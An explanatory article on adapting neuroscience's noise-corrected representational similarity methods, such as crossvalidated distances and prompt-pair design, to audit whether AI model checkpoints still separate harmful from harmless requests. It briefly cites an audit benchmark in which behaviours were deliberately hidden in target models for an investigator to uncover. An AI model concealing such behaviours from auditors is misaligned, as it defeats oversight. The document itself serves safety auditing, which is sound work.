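# Noise-normalized comparison of neural representations for auditing AI models

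## What is being compared, and why neuroscientists correct for noise

Noise-normalized comparison of neural representations is a set of statistical methods that correct for random variation in measurements. They measure how far apart a system's internal responses to different inputs are, and whether two systems separate those inputs in the same way. Neuroscientists developed the methods for brain recordings, but the same calculations work on any list of numbers that a system produces in response to an input, so they can also be applied to artificial neural networks. An auditor can use them to test whether an AI model still separates dangerous requests from innocent ones after retraining. Researchers have tried some of the methods on AI models, but no published safety audit appears to have used all of them.

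### Activations, checkpoints and probes

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives from the layer below into new numbers. At each layer and token position, the model holds one vector, called an activation, which is often several thousand numbers long. Getting a single vector for a whole sentence requires choosing a layer and a way to reduce the token vectors to one. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses one pass through the model per sentence and averages the second-to-last layer's activations over the sentence's tokens.

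Activations depend on the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. In fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, perhaps to make it better at customer service or more willing to refuse. In unlearning, they train it further to remove something, such as knowledge useful for building a weapon, while trying to leave the rest intact. In both cases, an auditor can run the same prompts through the checkpoints from before and after the further training.

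The most common tool for reading activations is the probe, a simple classifier that usually computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. If a probe can sort harmful from harmless requests on prompts outside its training set, the activations contain that distinction, but the model may not use it. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) reserves the word "representation" for activity that other brain regions read and act on, and notes that observation alone cannot establish this. An audit that only measures activations must therefore use a weaker definition, in which a safety-relevant representation is activation structure that distinguishes inputs or states that matter for safety, whether or not the model uses it.

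### Why look inside at all

Most auditors work from outside the model, submitting inputs and reading outputs. White-box access, as *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes it, adds the weights, activations and gradients (how the output would change if the internal numbers changed slightly).

One reason to compare models' internal representations is that a model can give the same output for inputs that differ in a way the auditor cares about. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave Minerva-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, 124 pairs of prompts, each consisting of a professionally risky request and a minimally different safe control. The model complied with both prompts in 59 pairs and refused both in another 20, so its visible behaviour was the same for the risky and safe prompts in 79 pairs, or 64 percent. It behaved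 differently in only 22. If fine-tuning removed such a model's internal distinction between risky and safe prompts, its answers on those 79 pairs could stay exactly the same. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot separate two models that act alike on all of them, while internal states sometimes can, if the two models compute their answers differently. The paper does not claim that white-box access solves the problem.

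*AuditBench* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. An AI investigator tried to uncover behaviours that researchers had hidden in target models, using a different tool each time. The best black-box tools beat every white-box tool. The white-box tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for one group of targets and made almost no difference for another. Finding an unknown behaviour is different from measuring whether a known distinction has changed, so the result does not count directly against the methods described here, but it is a good reason to treat them as a supplement to behavioural testing. Another reason for caution is that Davide and Collovà found that a property can be readable from the activations without controlling what the model generates.

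### Comparing distances instead of units

Neuroscientists can't fully match two animals' brains neuron to neuron, because different animals have different numbers of neurons. Scanner data is harder still to match, because a scanner records voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. In November 2008, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed a way round the problem in *Representational similarity analysis*. Their method, known as RSA, measures how dissimilar a system's responses are to every pair of conditions (the images, sounds or prompts) and puts the results in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. The rows and columns are the conditions, which both systems share, so researchers can compare the two tables without matching neurons or voxels.

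A month later Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, used this approach to compare monkeys and people. Two monkeys and four people looked at the same 92 pictures of objects. The monkey data came from electrode recordings of 674 single neurons and the human data from 316 voxels, in a brain region involved in object recognition. The team computed one RDM per species, each with 4,186 distinct pairs, and the two sets of distances correlated at 0.49. In both species, the strongest division was between animate and inanimate objects. The distances also correlated among the animate objects alone (0.51) and, more weakly, among the inanimate ones (0.20), so that shared division did not account for the whole match.

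A small example has three conditions: harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmless requests with alarming wording ("how do I kill a Python process?"). Model A has two units, and its average activation is (1, 1) for harmless requests, (3, 1) for harmful ones and (1, 2) for alarmingly worded ones. The squared distance between two conditions is the sum of the squared differences between their vectors. This is 2² + 0² = 4 for harmless and harmful requests, 0² + 1² = 1 for harmless and alarmingly worded ones, and 2² + 1² = 5 for harmful and alarmingly worded ones.

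| | Harmless | Harmful | Alarming wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Alarming wording | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Model B has four units, and its averages are (2, 2, 0, 1), (3, 3, 1, 2) and (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5). No unit in B behaves like any unit in A, yet the same arithmetic again gives 4, 1 and 5, so the two RDMs are identical. They don't show that a single unit carries the whole difference between harmful and harmless in A, while all four units share it in B. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) explain in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* that the distances stay the same when the whole set of activations is rotated or shifted, so they determine how well the conditions separate but not which units separate them.

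A third model might give 4, 5 and 1, which shows that one entry can stay the same while others change. Its harmful and harmless requests are as far apart as before, but the alarmingly worded ones are now close to the harmful ones, as one would expect in a model that refuses harmless questions about Python processes.

Training can move a distinction from some units to others. This complicates comparing even two checkpoints of one model, where unit 17 before fine-tuning is still unit 17 afterwards and an auditor could subtract one checkpoint's activations from the other's. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares fine-tuned versions of the same model both vector by vector and with a score that ignores rotation. If training had only rotated the activation space, the vector-by-vector similarity could drop a lot while the other score stayed near its maximum.

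### Why brain data forced a theory of noise

The averages so far have been exact, but averages of brain responses never are. The response to one picture varies from trial to trial, the scanner adds errors, and volunteers can lie still for only so long, which limits how much data can be collected. The human half of the monkey study used about seven and a half hours of scanning in total, across four people and 92 pictures. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte note that errors at neighbouring recording sites also tend to be correlated, in scanner data and even in recordings from implanted electrodes.

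Measurement noise inflates the squared distance between two patterns. Suppose two conditions evoke the same true pattern, (3, 1), but noise makes the first measure as (3.4, 0.8) and the second as (2.7, 1.3). The squared distance between the measurements is 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74, while the true distance is zero. Measuring again would give a different distance, but it would also be positive, because squaring removes the signs that might have let the errors cancel. Guo and Schütt point out in *(Bonus) Tutorial 4*, a teaching notebook, that the inflation is worst in high-dimensional data. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions.

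Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, warn that the inflation differs from pair to pair whenever some conditions are noisier than others or their errors are correlated. Uniform inflation would do little harm to comparisons within an RDM, but uneven inflation can create a pattern that has nothing to do with the brain. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian method for reducing bias in neural representational similarity analysis*, found such a pattern in scans from a task with 16 conditions, some of which always came close together in time. Standard RSA gave a highly structured similarity matrix, and the same analysis of pure white noise gave nearly the same matrix. The structure came from the timing of the experiment, because the blood signal that a scanner records is slow and the estimates for neighbouring events therefore shared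 their errors. In simulations, averaging over 20 participants made the false pattern smoother but did not remove it. Weak signals and few repetitions made it worse.

Correlated noise causes a separate difficulty. Guo and Schütt simulate two neurons whose errors rise and fall together, and choose two pairs of stimuli separated by the same raw distance. One pair is much harder to tell apart because the line joining its stimuli runs along the direction in which the noise is largest.

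Neuroscientists correct for noise in three ways. Crossvalidation estimates the difference between two conditions twice, from separate halves of the data, and multiplies the two estimates so that independent errors average out to zero. Whitening rescales the measurements so that noise is equally large in every direction. A noise ceiling estimates the best agreement possible given the quality of the data. Without it, nobody can tell whether the 0.49 between monkey and human is a middling match or close to the best possible with those recordings.

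Running the same prompt twice through the same checkpoint of a language model gives practically the same activation, without the noise that a scanner or a volunteer's movement adds to brain recordings. The variation comes from the choice of prompts. Guo and Schütt mention that AI researchers, too, compare models on samples of inputs. An auditor who wants to know about harmful requests in general can measure only some of them, and a different batch would have produced a different average.

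### The question an audit has to answer

Suppose an auditor runs 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts through a model and finds that the squared distance between the two groups' average activations at a middle layer is 4.0. The developer then fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations, and the auditor repeats the measurement and gets 3.3, about a sixth less. Has the separation really shrunk across all the harmful and harmless requests that these prompts represent? If so, has it shrunk by more than innocuous training would shrink it?

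A real weakening would produce that gap. So would any of these:

- The choice of prompts. With a fresh batch for the second reading, both averages would have moved even if the model had not changed. With the same batch, fine-tuning may have affected these hundred prompts and hardly touched the wider classes.
- Noise inflation, which is part of both readings. If fine-tuning made the model's responses to different harmful prompts more alike, there would be less scatter to inflate the second reading, and it would fall although the true separation stayed where it was.
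- A change of scale. If every activation shrank by 9 percent, the squared distance would drop from 4.0 to 3.3 with all the conditions in the same relative positions.
- A change in the noise itself, if the auditor measures distance in units of noise. A 21 percent rise in the variance within each class gives the same drop while the averages stay still.
- The ordinary variability of training. Two runs that differ only in the random order of their examples end in slightly different models, and 0.7 may be well within the usual spread.
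- The measuring procedure: another layer or token position, a system prompt present in one reading and absent from the other, lower numerical precision.

Several of these can act at once, and in opposite directions, so a second reading of 4.0 would not have settled the matter either.

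## Choosing the prompts and deciding what counts as noise

When a squared distance falls from 4.0 to 3.3, an auditor needs to know whether noise alone could have caused the drop. Repeating a prompt barely changes the activation, so the auditor has to compare the drop with some other kind of variation, and the choice of variation determines what the finding is about.

### What can vary when the model does not

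A little variation remains even with a fixed prompt and a fixed checkpoint. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the order changes because servers group incoming requests into batches, and graphics chips split up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size typically moved the activation at the last prompt token by 0.5 to 1.3 percent. In 32-bit precision, two of the three models gave identical activations for at least 99.9 percent of prompts. Across all changes of batch size and precision, only 0.076 percent of probe verdicts on the prompt flipped. Those probes classified film reviews and spam, and Khatri expects safety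 probes, which face harder cases, to be more sensitive.

Generated text is much less stable. A tiny shift can sometimes change the next token, and everything after it then differs. In bfloat16, changing the batch size left the two runs on different tokens in 25 percent of cases by the twentieth generated token. Where the text had diverged, 12.9 percent of the probe verdicts at that token flipped. To compare activations during an answer, an auditor can avoid this problem by generating the answer once and running that fixed text through both checkpoints, though one checkpoint will then be processing text it might never have generated.

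Rounding error is too small to serve as the noise estimate. An auditor who ran every prompt ten times and treated the runs as replicates would be measuring only rounding error. The estimated noise would be close to zero, and nearly any two checkpoints would look significantly different. The other sources of variation that could count as noise are larger, and each supports a different claim.

| What varies | What a difference that holds up across it supports |
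|---|---|
| Batch size and numerical precision | The measurement will come out the same on another machine |
| Paraphrases of one prompt | The two checkpoints differ on this request, however a user words it |
| Other prompts of the same class | The two checkpoints differ on the class of requests that the prompts sample |
| Token positions within a prompt | The difference runs through the text; tokens of one prompt share a topic, so they add much less evidence than the same number of prompts |
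| Sampled continuations (answers generated with some randomness) | The two checkpoints differ in the states they pass through while answering these prompts |
| Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run | The difference is more than a passing fluctuation in that run |
| Fine-tuning seeds | This fine-tuning recipe, applied to this base model, changes the separation |
| Pretraining seeds | The recipe has the same effect on other base models trained in the same way |

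Most auditors will have two checkpoints and a few hundred prompts, and adding prompts still leaves them with one training run on each side. They can conclude that checkpoint B separates harmful from harmless requests less well than checkpoint A, but not that customer-service fine-tuning weakens the separation, because the same fine-tuning might not do so with a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples). The narrower conclusion is enough for deciding whether to release checkpoint B, but a developer choosing between training recipes needs the broader one.

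Comparing training recipes using a single run of each can mislead. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models that differed in their data and seeds. Two models built on the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks, while models from separate pretraining runs on the same data differed noticeably. Comparing two sets of pretraining data using one model each gave the wrong order of vulnerability in 23.4 percent of cases. These results concern refusals, and activations might vary more or less between runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) offers a resampling procedure for comparing recipes that accounts for the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the limited test data together. It needs several trained models per recipe, which few outside auditors will have.

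### Naming the unit, the replicates and the protocols

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) propose that researchers name the unit, the replicates and the protocols before any analysis. The unit is the thing being measured, such as a benchmark question. A replicate is one instance of the variation that researchers will average over. A protocol is a setting that the reported result mentions by name, and researchers report results for each protocol separately.

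The model behind the rule is short. If x(i, s) is the measurement of unit i under replicate s, then

x(i, s) = t(i) + e(i, s),

where t(i) is the target value and e(i, s) is the noise. Li and Ni define the target as the average over the whole population of replicates. So the choice of replicates fixes more than the error bar: it also fixes the quantity being estimated. An average over paraphrases of one question and an average over many questions are different targets, and one can change while the other stays put.

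In their main example, Li and Ni rank language models on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. They asked each question in 16 ways, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options, first with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and then with two (two-shot). Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points zero-shot but lost to it by 16.6 points two-shot. Averaging the two results puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals on four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

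Wording and option order are replicates, since nobody reports "accuracy with the second wording". The number of solved examples is a protocol, since people do report "two-shot accuracy". Li and Ni recommend treating a doubtful setting as a protocol, because averaging over a real protocol can produce a winner that doesn't exist, while separating two protocols that agree only makes a true difference harder to detect. In their simulations with stable rankings, the separated analysis was correct for 89.5 percent of pairs, compared with nearly 100 percent for the averaged one.

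For the customer-service model, the units are the conditions, such as harmful requests, and the replicates are the individual prompts. The layer, the token position and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions before the user's text) are protocols, because a reader would need to know them. If the distance fell at layer 16 and rose by the same amount at layer 24, an average over layers would show no change.

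Training seeds can serve as replicates for some measurements but not others. Li and Ni trained the same image network from three seeds and correlated each dimension of its activations across seeds. The average correlation was 0.003, because the same information ended up in different dimensions each time. After they rotated one network's activations to match another's, fitting the rotation on separate images, the average correlation rose to 0.813. Distances between pairs of images had a correlation of 0.823 across seeds without any rotation. An auditor who averages over seeds should therefore average distances rather than the activations of single units.

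### Which conditions go into the comparison

Researchers fix the list of conditions before they calculate any distance, often without much discussion. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested how much the list matters in a case where they knew the right answer. Vowels have a well-established acoustic arrangement, set by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. Using recordings in fifteen languages, they computed the distances between vowel categories in twenty-seven representations of the sound, including trained speech models, simple spectral descriptions and networks with random weights. They scored each representation by the correlation between its distances and the acoustic ones.

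They then varied the list by drawing 500 random subsets of the 28 English vowel categories at each of several sizes, and recalculated the gap in score between a trained speech model and a spectral description for each subset. The gap averaged 0.0545. Two analysts who drew different subsets of five categories would get gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the average gap.

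The average gap differed by only 0.005 between five categories and twenty-eight, but single draws varied much more when there were few categories. The standard deviation across draws was 0.144 with five categories, 0.047 with twelve and 0.023 with twenty. Some of that decrease is automatic, because two draws of twenty from twenty-eight categories must overlap heavily, but a small list is still clearly more likely to give a misleading gap. The ranking of all twenty-seven representations was also much more consistent between two draws of fourteen categories (a correlation of 0.926) than between two draws of five (0.539).

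Two other common decisions also shifted the results:

- Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the six weakest representations by 0.1225 on average and the six strongest by only 0.0284. The coarser list flattered the weak ones.
- Discarding short recordings of vowels, on the ground that their acoustics are unreliable, moved the gap for Polish from -0.047 to -0.002 as the cut-off rose from zero to 100 milliseconds. A quick check of which vowels the filter removed did not predict how much damage it would do.

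The sizes of these effects are specific to vowels, and a single harmful-versus-harmless distance is a different statistic from a correlation between two tables. But an auditor faces the same decisions. "Harmful requests" might cover weapons, fraud and self-harm, or only the first two. If fine-tuning weakened the distinction only for fraud, merging the categories could dilute the change enough to hide it. The auditor might also drop prompts that are too long or that a checkpoint answers with gibberish, and the gibberish filter removes different prompts for different checkpoints. Khaous and Wisniewski advise reporting each condition separately, stating the rule for including inputs and repeating the analysis with other cut-offs.

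They also warn that reliable measurements can still be wrong. To check their acoustic measurements, they split the recordings into halves and compared the two resulting tables of distances, which agreed almost perfectly (a median of 0.997 across languages). But software that estimates resonances sometimes jumps by an octave, and if it does so consistently, the error appears in both halves and the agreement stays high. The check detects only errors that differ between the halves. Similarly, if every harmful prompt in an audit ended in a question mark and every harmless one in a full stop, the difference in punctuation would appear in both halves of the data, and the check would not detect the problem.

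### Seeds and stimuli

Many AI papers report the spread across a few training seeds as their only error bar. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) shows how much that can leave out. The study compared five versions of a small vision network with brain scans of three people who had looked at the same 720 pictures. One version was untrained, the other four were trained with different learning rules, and each had five seeds. In IT, a brain area involved in recognising objects, the standard deviation of the scores across seeds was between 0.0005 and 0.0020. Judged by seeds alone, networks trained with backpropagation, the standard learning rule, would look clearly better than untrained ones in IT, because all five scored above all five untrained networks.

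Resampling the pictures, however, gave a 95 percent interval of -0.014 to 0.004 for the untrained network's score minus the trained one's, so a different set of pictures might well have reversed the order. The seeds contribute a standard error of roughly 0.001 or less to each average, while the pictures contribute a standard error of nearly 0.005 to the difference. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* states that, for brain data, a claim about new stimuli needs an analysis that treats the stimuli as a random sample, whether or not it treats the people as one.

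The same study's headline result was repeatable but fragile. The untrained network matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than the trained network did, by 0.031, and the interval from resampling pictures was far from zero. A second paper, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026), found that the advantage appeared in all five seeds with pictures 224 pixels wide but vanished at 32 pixels, the size used in training. Nobody had treated picture size as a protocol choice. A third paper, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (Leutenegger, 2026), which came out in November, traced the advantage to a processing choice. The brain data still contained an average response pattern common to all the pictures, so the distances mostly reflected how strongly each picture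 drove that pattern. With the network's units standardised, the untrained network fell behind by 0.011. More seeds, or more pictures processed in the same way, would not have exposed this. Leutenegger added a notice to the first paper that its headline result is not robust to such choices, although the untrained network keeps its advantage when the distances are Euclidean (ordinary straight-line distances). The follow-up work did not re-test the IT comparison.

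Seeds sometimes matter a lot. In one comparison on gaze data, *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) found the uncertainty from training runs to be about six times the uncertainty from images. In another, a difference looked significant when the researchers resampled images from three training runs, but it disappeared when they trained two more. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, changed only the random starting weights of image classifiers and got substantially different representations in the middle and upper layers, even though the networks classified about equally well. Reusing a seed doesn't fully remove the variation. Leutenegger's retrained networks reproduced their V1 scores only to about 0.002, because some training calculations run in an unpredictable order.

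So an auditor can't reuse the ratio of seed variation to prompt variation from another study. With only one checkpoint on each side of the comparison, resampling prompts gives a valid interval for those two checkpoints but doesn't measure the variation between training runs.

### A prompt design for harmful and harmless requests

*False Sense of Security* (2025) gives the main reason to choose prompts carefully. Probes trained to detect harmful inputs scored above 98 percent on prompts from the same datasets, but their scores fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on prompts from other datasets. The paper attributes the drop to superficial patterns that separated the harmful and harmless examples in each dataset. Such patterns can also affect the distance between representations. If the harmful prompts come from a collection of jailbreaks and the harmless ones from a list of trivia questions,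 most of the distance may be unrelated to harm.

The remedy is to write the prompts in pairs that share a topic and differ as little as possible except in harm. Both prompts in a pair then go into the same several templates, which are fixed sentence frames.

| Topic | Template | Harmful | Harmless | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks | Question | How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door? | How do I fix the lock on my neighbour's door? | A |
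| Locks | Instruction | Explain how to pick the lock on my neighbour's door. | Explain how to fix the lock on my neighbour's door. | A |
| Passwords | Question | How do I steal a colleague's password? | How do I reset a colleague's password? | B |
| Passwords | Instruction | Explain how to steal a colleague's password. | Explain how to reset a colleague's password. | B |

The two prompts in a pair should have the same ending and about the same number of tokens. Khatri notes that an early layer's activation is mostly determined by the current token, so prompts with different last words will differ at the last position regardless of their meaning. Because both classes use every template equally often, a template that shifts all activations in one direction cancels out in the difference between the classes. Harmless requests with alarming wording, like the one about killing a Python process,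 are a useful third condition. Without them, a large distance might mean only that the model reacts to violent verbs.

Several templates are worth the trouble. Li and Ni found that a single way of asking measured the difficulty of benchmark questions poorly, with a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model, meaning that at least 35 percent of the variation in difficulty would not reappear under another wording and option order. Even so, topics usually deserve more of the budget. With N topics and T templates, the error variance of a class average is approximately

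(variance between topics) / N + (variance between wordings) / (N × T).

Suppose the variance is 4 between topics and 1 between wordings of the same topic. With sixty prompts made from 15 topics in four templates, the variance of the mean is 4/15 + 1/60, or about 0.28, compared with 4/60 + 1/60, or about 0.08, if each prompt has its own topic. Adding more templates for the same topics doesn't reduce the first term, so paraphrases can't replace additional topics. If there is time to write the prompts, the auditor can use all four templates for each of the sixty topics. The auditor should also spread the topics over several named kinds of harm to get a separate result for each.

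Both checkpoints should receive the same prompts, at the same precision and batch size. Li and Ni show that using different prompts can produce a false winner. They compared each model with itself, using one half of its prompt configurations against the other half, so any winner was false. The analysis that averaged over the zero-shot and two-shot settings declared a consistent winner in 18.7 percent of the splits, and the one that kept them separate did so in 3.6 percent.

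Crossvalidation needs two halves of the data with independent errors, so every version of a topic, harmful and harmless, goes into the same half, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose that something peculiar about locks makes that topic's harmful and harmless prompts differ more than most. If half A contained the question about locks and half B the instruction, both estimates would include that peculiarity, and it would increase the distance when they were multiplied instead of cancelling out. Leutenegger had a similar problem with the brain data. Two of the volunteers had seen the pictures in the same order, so pictures from the same scanning run shared disturbances unrelated to their content. In one visual area, the two volunteers' tables of distances correlated at 0.062 when the analysis included pairs of pictures from the same run and at 0.023 when it excluded them.

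Templates may appear in both halves if the auditor only wants to make a claim about those templates. To make a claim about new wordings, the auditor needs some templates that appear in only one half. Li and Ni tried a version of this, calibrating on two of their four wordings and checking on the other two. Between 1.6 and 5.0 percent of the settled rankings changed direction, depending on the benchmark. The auditor should also fix the assignment to halves before looking at any distances. Splitting the same prompts a hundred times adds no new prompts, so an auditor who counts each split as new evidence will find changes that aren't there.

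## Estimating the distance between two sets of activations without noise bias

Once every topic has been assigned to a half, the auditor can measure how far apart the harmful and harmless requests are. The simplest calculation ignores the halves and takes the squared distance between the average of all the harmful activations and the average of all the harmless ones. This is a plug-in distance, because it puts the measured averages into a formula meant for the true ones. It is too large on average, by an amount that depends on how much the activations scatter and how many prompts there are.

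### How much noise adds

Let δ be the true difference between the two class means, which an auditor would find by averaging over every possible prompt of each class. The measured difference is δ + e, where e is the error from using a sample. Its squared length is

|δ + e|² = |δ|² + 2(δ · e) + |e|²,

where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Over many samples of prompts, e averages to zero, so the middle term does too. The last term can't average to zero, because a squared length is never negative.

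The average size of the last term depends on the noise covariance. This is a matrix with the variance of each activation dimension across prompts of one class on its diagonal, and the covariances between dimensions everywhere else. The sum of the diagonal, called the trace, is the total variance. Averaging n independent prompts divides every variance by n, and the errors of the two averages add up, so

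expected plug-in distance = |δ|² + trace × (1/nA + 1/nB),

where nA and nB are the numbers of prompts in the two classes. If the classes scatter by different amounts, each contributes its own trace divided by its own n. If the prompts come in topic pairs, a topic's peculiarities partly cancel when the auditor subtracts one class from the other. The excess is then the trace of the covariance of the within-topic differences, divided by the number of topics.

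Suppose the true squared distance is 5, there are 50 prompts per class and the trace is 100. The excess is 100 × (1/50 + 1/50) = 4, so the plug-in estimate is 9 on average. Fine-tuning then scatters the activations more, which raises the trace to 150, but doesn't move either mean. The excess grows to 6 and the average plug-in estimate rises to 11, so the auditor reports a 22 percent increase even though the true distance hasn't changed.

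The excess can also make a change look smaller. If the true distance halved from 5 to 2.5 while the trace stayed at 100, the plug-in distance would fall only 28 percent, from 9 to 6.5. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, warn that this bias complicates comparisons between brain regions or people with different noise levels, especially comparisons of ratios. Two checkpoints can also differ in noise level.

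With enough prompts, the excess becomes negligible. At 5,000 prompts per class, a covariance trace of 100 adds only 0.04 to the squared distance. The excess matters when there are few prompts and many dimensions, which is usually the case when someone writes matched prompts by hand.

Measuring distance in units of noise doesn't remove the excess. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary squared distance after whitening, which gives every dimension a variance of 1, so the trace equals the number of dimensions. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 50 prompts per class, the excess is 4,096 × 0.04, or about 164. Two classes with the same mean would look almost 13 noise standard deviations apart. If the auditor knew the noise covariance exactly, the excess would be the same at both checkpoints, and subtracting one distance from the other would cancel it. In practice the auditor has to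 estimate the covariance separately at each checkpoint from a few hundred prompts, so the excess may not cancel.

### Multiplying two independent differences

A squared length is a vector multiplied by itself, so the plug-in distance multiplies the error by itself too. Crossvalidation multiplies two unrelated errors instead, one from each half of the data. Neuroscientists call the version with noise weighting the crossvalidated squared Mahalanobis distance, or crossnobis distance. The calculation has four steps:

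1. Split the topics into two halves.
2. In each half, subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. This gives d₁ = δ + e₁ and d₂ = δ + e₂.
3. Multiply the two differences through the inverse of the noise covariance Σ, which gives d₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ d₂. This is the same as whitening both differences and taking their dot product. Noisy dimensions get less weight, and so do dimensions whose noise is strongly correlated.
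4. Repeat with other splits and average the results.

Multiplying out the third step gives

d₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ d₂ = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ + δᵀ Σ⁻¹ e₂ + e₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ + e₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ e₂.

The first term is the true squared distance. The second and third each contain one error multiplied by something fixed, so they average to zero. The fourth is the product of two independent errors, and it also averages to zero because e₂ averages to zero whatever the value of e₁. In the plug-in distance, the same error appears in both places, so this term is always positive.

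In the earlier example of two conditions with the same true pattern, (3, 1), the measured difference was (0.7, -0.5), with a squared length of 0.74. Suppose a second, independent half of the data gives (2.8, 1.1) and (3.1, 0.9). Their difference is (-0.3, 0.2), and its squared length is also positive, at 0.13. But the dot product of the two differences is 0.7 × (-0.3) + (-0.5) × 0.2 = -0.31. Other halves would give some products above zero and some below, and their average would approach the true distance of zero.

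Splitting the data removes only the bias caused by errors that are independent between the two halves. Anything that separates the classes in both halves, such as the punctuation marks mentioned earlier, still counts as part of δ.

The auditor also needs an estimate of Σ. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte note that an inaccurate estimate introduces a multiplicative bias, which scales true distances up or down but leaves a true zero at zero. The auditor can therefore still test whether a checkpoint separates two classes at all. Comparing a distance of 4.0 at one checkpoint with 3.3 at another is less reliable, because the bias may differ between them.

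The data can be split into more than two parts. Brain imaging studies usually hold out one scanning run at a time, multiply its difference by the average difference from all the other runs, and average the products over runs. In an audit, each topic can serve as a run, and the result is the average product over all pairs of different topics. For plain squared Euclidean distance, this exactly equals the plug-in distance minus the estimated excess, so crossvalidation is just a convenient way to make that correction.

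Using many parts makes the estimate steadier than using two halves. Diedrichsen and colleagues worked out how much it scatters. They divide every distance by the number of dimensions, so that they can compare brain regions of different sizes. Without that division, and with perfect whitening, their formula for one distance becomes

variance = 4vD + 2v²P × M/(M − 1),

where D is the true squared distance, P the number of dimensions, M the number of equal parts and v = 1/nA + 1/nB. The last factor is 2 for two halves and about 1.02 for 50 topics. Averaging over many random halvings gets close to the second figure.

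For the model with 4,096 dimensions and 50 prompts per class, when the true distance is zero, the estimate has a standard deviation of 5.1 with a single pair of halves and 3.7 with 50 parts. Both are far below the excess of 164, but neither is small. The first term of the formula adds more scatter as the true distance grows. Diedrichsen and colleagues also show that the estimates of two distances that share a condition, such as the distances from harmful prompts to harmless ones and to alarmingly worded ones, tend to be wrong in the same direction.

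van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe crossvalidated distances as standard in RSA. Their free software calculates them, provided that the data contain several independent measurements of each condition. A single average activation per class, which is all that some researchers save, isn't enough.

### Negative distances

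An estimate of a squared distance can be negative, even though the squared distance itself cannot. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that when the true distance is zero, crossvalidated estimates are distributed symmetrically around zero. A noisy estimate that could never be negative would be too high on average in that case.

The auditor should keep negative distance estimates through every average and comparison, because replacing them with zero puts back part of the bias that crossvalidation removed. Suppose the auditor measures the distance at each of 30 layers, none of which separates the two classes, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 3.7. The 30 estimates average out near zero, but replacing the negative ones with zero raises the expected average to about 1.5, and measuring another hundred such layers wouldn't bring it down.

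A negative value doesn't mean that the conditions are "more than identical". In *Negative Euclidean distances after cross-validation for RSA*, a thread on the neuroimaging forum Neurostars, Haeme asked whether the sign meant anything. A user called Martin replied that negative values can occur by chance, especially when the signal is weak, but that large ones all over the matrix point to a confound in the design, possibly something correlated with the conditions in only part of the data.

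An audit could easily have this fault. Suppose phrasing a request as a question instead of an instruction shifts the activation by a vector t. In half A, all the harmful prompts are questions and all the harmless ones are instructions, and in half B the reverse is true. The two differences are then δ + t and δ − t, and their plain inner product averages |δ|² − |t|². If the phrasing shifts the activations more than the harmfulness does, the estimate will be negative however many prompts the auditor adds. Balancing questions and instructions across the harmful and harmless prompts in each half prevents this. A distance estimate several standard deviations below zero is therefore a reason to recheck the prompts.

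### A calibration with as many dimensions as a small language model

These results come from algebra and from brain imaging. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) tested the same idea on artificial data with 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, before using it on real language models. Their "cross-fitted" estimate computes the difference in means separately on each half of the data, computes the noise covariance on one half, and averages over four random splits. They report the separation s, the square root of the squared Mahalanobis distance.

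With 300 samples and a true separation of zero, the plug-in estimate was 3.24 and the cross-fitted estimate was 0.50. If the two classes are the same size, each has 150 samples, and the formula for the excess gives an expected squared distance of 768 × 2/150 = 10.24, whose square root is 3.20. The difference between 3.20 and 3.24 is well within chance variation, so noise inflation accounts for practically all of the apparent separation.

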